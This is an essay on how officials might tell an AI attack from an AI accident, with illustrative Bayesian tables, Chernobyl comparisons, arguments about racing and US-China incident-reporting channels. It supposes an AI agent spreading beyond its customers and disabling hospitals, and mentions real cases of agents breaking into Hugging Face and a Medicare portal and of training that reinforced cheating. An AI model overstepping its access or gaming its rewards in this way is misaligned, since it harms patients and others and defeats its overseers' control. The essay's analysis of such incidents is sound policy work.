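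Some events would be both an attack and an accident. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world and disabled computers at shipping companies, drug makers and American hospitals. The White House called it a "reckless and indiscriminate" attack, and the United States imposed sanctions. If a Chinese military AI agent similarly went beyond its target, people could reasonably see both aggression and recklessness, and the recklessness would make the aggression look worse.

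### A hospital example

Suppose a Chinese company sells an AI agent that finds and repairs faults in its customers' networks. The agent spreads beyond those customers and disables hospital networks in Germany, Japan and the United States. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances drive to more distant hospitals, and some patients die. Investigators trace the activity to the company's servers. For several days neither the company nor the Chinese government says anything.

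Many people would take the silence as a sign of guilt. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, how much the silence should count depends on how much more often it would follow an attack than an accident. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Say that an official starts with a 30 per cent chance that this was an attack, and expects silence after 90 per cent of attacks and 60 per cent of accidents. Out of 1,000 such cases, silence would follow 270 of the 300 attacks and 420 of the 700 accidents. Attacks would make up 270 of the 690 silent cases:

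(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The silence raises the estimated probability that it was an attack only from 30 to about 39 per cent, because people who have caused an accident often keep quiet too, as Moscow did after Chernobyl, or don't yet know about it, as OpenAI didn't for weeks after the Medicare breach. In the first hours, silence is so likely after either an accident or an attack that it is hardly evidence.

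A prompt admission would count for much more. On the same assumptions the company would speak up quickly after 10 per cent of attacks and 40 per cent of accidents, so an admission would lower the chance of an attack to about 10 per cent. The table adds some other findings, each on its own and each starting from 30 per cent:

| Finding | Probability after an attack | Probability after an accident | Revised chance of an attack |
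|---|---|---|---|
| Several days of silence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Prompt admission | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| The company also supplies the Chinese military | 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% |
| The agent disabled hospitals in China too | 0.2 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Company records show harmless instructions | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3% |

Silence and military links together would bring the chance of an attack to about 51 per cent if they were independent evidence. They probably aren't, because a military supplier has reasons to be secretive after any failure. If the company then handed over records showing it had given harmless instructions, the figure would fall to 8 per cent, assuming the records were hard to fake. If investigators thought 40 per cent of attackers could produce convincing false ones, it would fall only to 41 per cent. Evidence that outsiders could check for themselves, such as damage to Chinese hospitals, might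 therefore persuade more people than a better explanation from the company.

An official's initial estimate of the chance of an attack often matters more than the evidence. After the same silence, an official who began at 10 per cent would move to 14, and one who began at 60 would move to 69. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it was an attack. A crisis over Taiwan that weekend would lead many people to start with the higher estimate, and they would be right to take the crisis into account.

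A government may also act even if it doesn't think an attack is more likely than not. If a defence ministry put the chance of an attack at 39 per cent, it could reasonably block the company's servers and put its own cyber forces on alert. Officials in Beijing who knew that the outage was an accident might then wonder what the Americans were preparing for.

### Blaming China or blaming AI

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared a possible Chinese AI disaster to Chernobyl in their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe". They pointed out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station while the world worried about the arms race. They blamed the accident on a flawed design, the operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling", and warned that Beijing's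 haste to make progress had invited disaster before.

China's record partly supports that warning. Officials hid the extent of the SARS outbreak in Beijing for weeks in 2003. In 2011, after China had built the world's largest high-speed rail network in only a few years, two trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people. Workers buried part of the wreckage, which many Chinese people saw as a cover-up, and a government inquiry later found serious flaws in the signalling equipment. Yet the crash did not lead Japan or France to doubt their own fast trains, which had long safety records. If an AI disaster seemed to result from Chinese haste and secrecy, Americans could likewise blame China without doubting the safety of their own AI.

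Events since 2023 have made it harder to blame a Chinese AI accident on authoritarian government. The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 came from an American company, and OpenAI took a long time to warn Australia even though it doesn't operate under an authoritarian government.

China also has experts who could explain an accident to foreigners, as Valery Legasov did for the Soviet Union in Vienna. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concluded that some of the association's experts seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but that it mainly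 represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models itself. After an accident, its experts might know only what the company or the government chose to tell them.

The best argument for extending the blame to American companies is that rivals share methods and therefore faults. American and Chinese companies both build their leading models by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of text and then rewarding them for completing tasks. The kind of training that reinforced cheating in OpenAI's models could do the same in Chinese ones. In 1986 Western reactor companies could point to the RBMK's graphite and its lack of a containment building, but an American AI executive would struggle to name a comparable difference. If Chinese companies trained their models on the output of American ones, as the US government alleges, they may even have copied some of the faults.

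Proving that two models share a fault may be impossible, though. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, in which a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could identify a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, argue that developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause and can only retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. After a Chinese accident, an American company could therefore insist that its own models were safer, and its critics would have no specific flaw to show the public, such as the one in Chernobyl's control rods.

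### Recklessness as a reason to race

Even people who correctly saw a Chinese accident as recklessness might want American AI development to speed up. If they expect whoever builds the most advanced AI first to gain enormous power, they may conclude that the careful side has to finish before the careless one. Evidence of Chinese recklessness would then make an American lead seem more valuable. This argument did not apply to Chernobyl, because building more reactors in Pennsylvania would not have made a Soviet reactor any less dangerous.

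Senior Americans already use parts of this argument. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". The same essay called for slowing down to improve safety, so fear of China does not always make people want to go faster.

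Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to turn some disasters to their advantage. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with the help of AI, they suggest, companies might say they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. They also recall that some American officials who already wanted to invade Iraq used 11 September to justify it. They also cite COVID-19, which by August 2025 had not led governments to stop the riskiest virus research. The American ban of July 2026 weakens that example, though it came more than six years after the pandemic began.

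Another set of invented numbers shows when racing would make sense. Suppose that the United States and China are equally likely to build the most powerful system first. If only one of them speeds up, its chance of being first rises to 70 per cent, but its system becomes 1.6 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. If both speed up, their chances are equal again and both systems are more dangerous. Before the accident, Americans put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent if their own side finishes first and 10 per cent if China does. Afterwards they raise the Chinese figure to 30 per cent. If they also extend the blame to AI in general, they raise their own to 15 per cent. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe in each case:

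| Americans' view | Neither speeds up | Only the US speeds up | Only China speeds up | Both speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 7.5% | 8.6% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Blame confined to China | 17.5% | 14.6% | 35.1% | 28.0% |
| Blame extended to AI | 22.5% | 25.8% | 38.1% | 36.0% |

If Americans blame only China for the accident, speeding up their own AI development lowers the risk whatever China does. If they think both countries share the faults, speeding up lowers the risk only when China does too, and the safest outcome is for both to hold back. The argument that rivals share faults can therefore remove the reason to race first, but not the fear that the other side will race anyway. The example leaves out the fear of Chinese domination, and someone who fears that more than an accident might want to race in every case.

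Shared faults also give each country a reason to help the other fix them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary of his findings, sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. If a developer explained why its AI agent had escaped its restrictions, a rival could likewise learn a good deal about how the developer trains models.

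### Warning each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Bessent publicly proposed one on 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. By 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments had confirmed it, along with a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the channel in nearly the same words, but the White House wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

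Both governments also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described these talks as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not require the two countries to trust each other first. Sun thought named contacts and agreed procedures could help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

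In the hospital example, a reliable channel would change how people should interpret silence. If Chinese officials promptly reported 80 per cent of accidents, an alert would lower the chance that the incident was an attack from 30 to about 5 per cent, but silence would raise it to 66 per cent. A government that gave no warning would therefore look guilty, even if its company had simply failed to notice what its agent was doing. An attacker could also send a false alert, which would be more useful the more weight people gave to alerts.

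The existing plan falls far short of that. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents at least listed what a country had to report, and it covered many countries. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not directly warn the German and Japanese hospitals in the example.

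Communication between American and Chinese officials has also failed in past crises. In 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. China was the victim, so its silence did not indicate guilt. Many Chinese people never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

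Companies would usually know about an AI accident before their governments did, but the researcher Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that the plan gave companies no role. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to fill that gap within the United States. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a structured argument that the model did not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then examine the model, look for the cause and make all the relevant companies improve their safeguards. Ortega based this proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

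The definition is useful because it includes near misses, which a rule based on deaths or damage would not cover. But the proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were part of internal training or testing. The 24 hours would also begin only when the company discovered the problem. OpenAI did not discover the Medicare breach for about eight weeks, so even a rule that covered it would have left Australia uninformed for that long. An international channel would need similar reporting rules in both countries, since neither government can pass on a warning it hasn't received.

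Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and quotes Trump's assurance that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their friendliness might make Trump more willing to accept Xi's explanation of an accident, though it would not bind Congress or the next president. According to Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That agreement could make it a little easier to believe that no commander had ordered an attack, but only if other countries could check that both armed forces were following it.

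Neither leader agreed to slow down. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi has his own interest in coordination, since Beijing objects to any measure that would stop China from catching up. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
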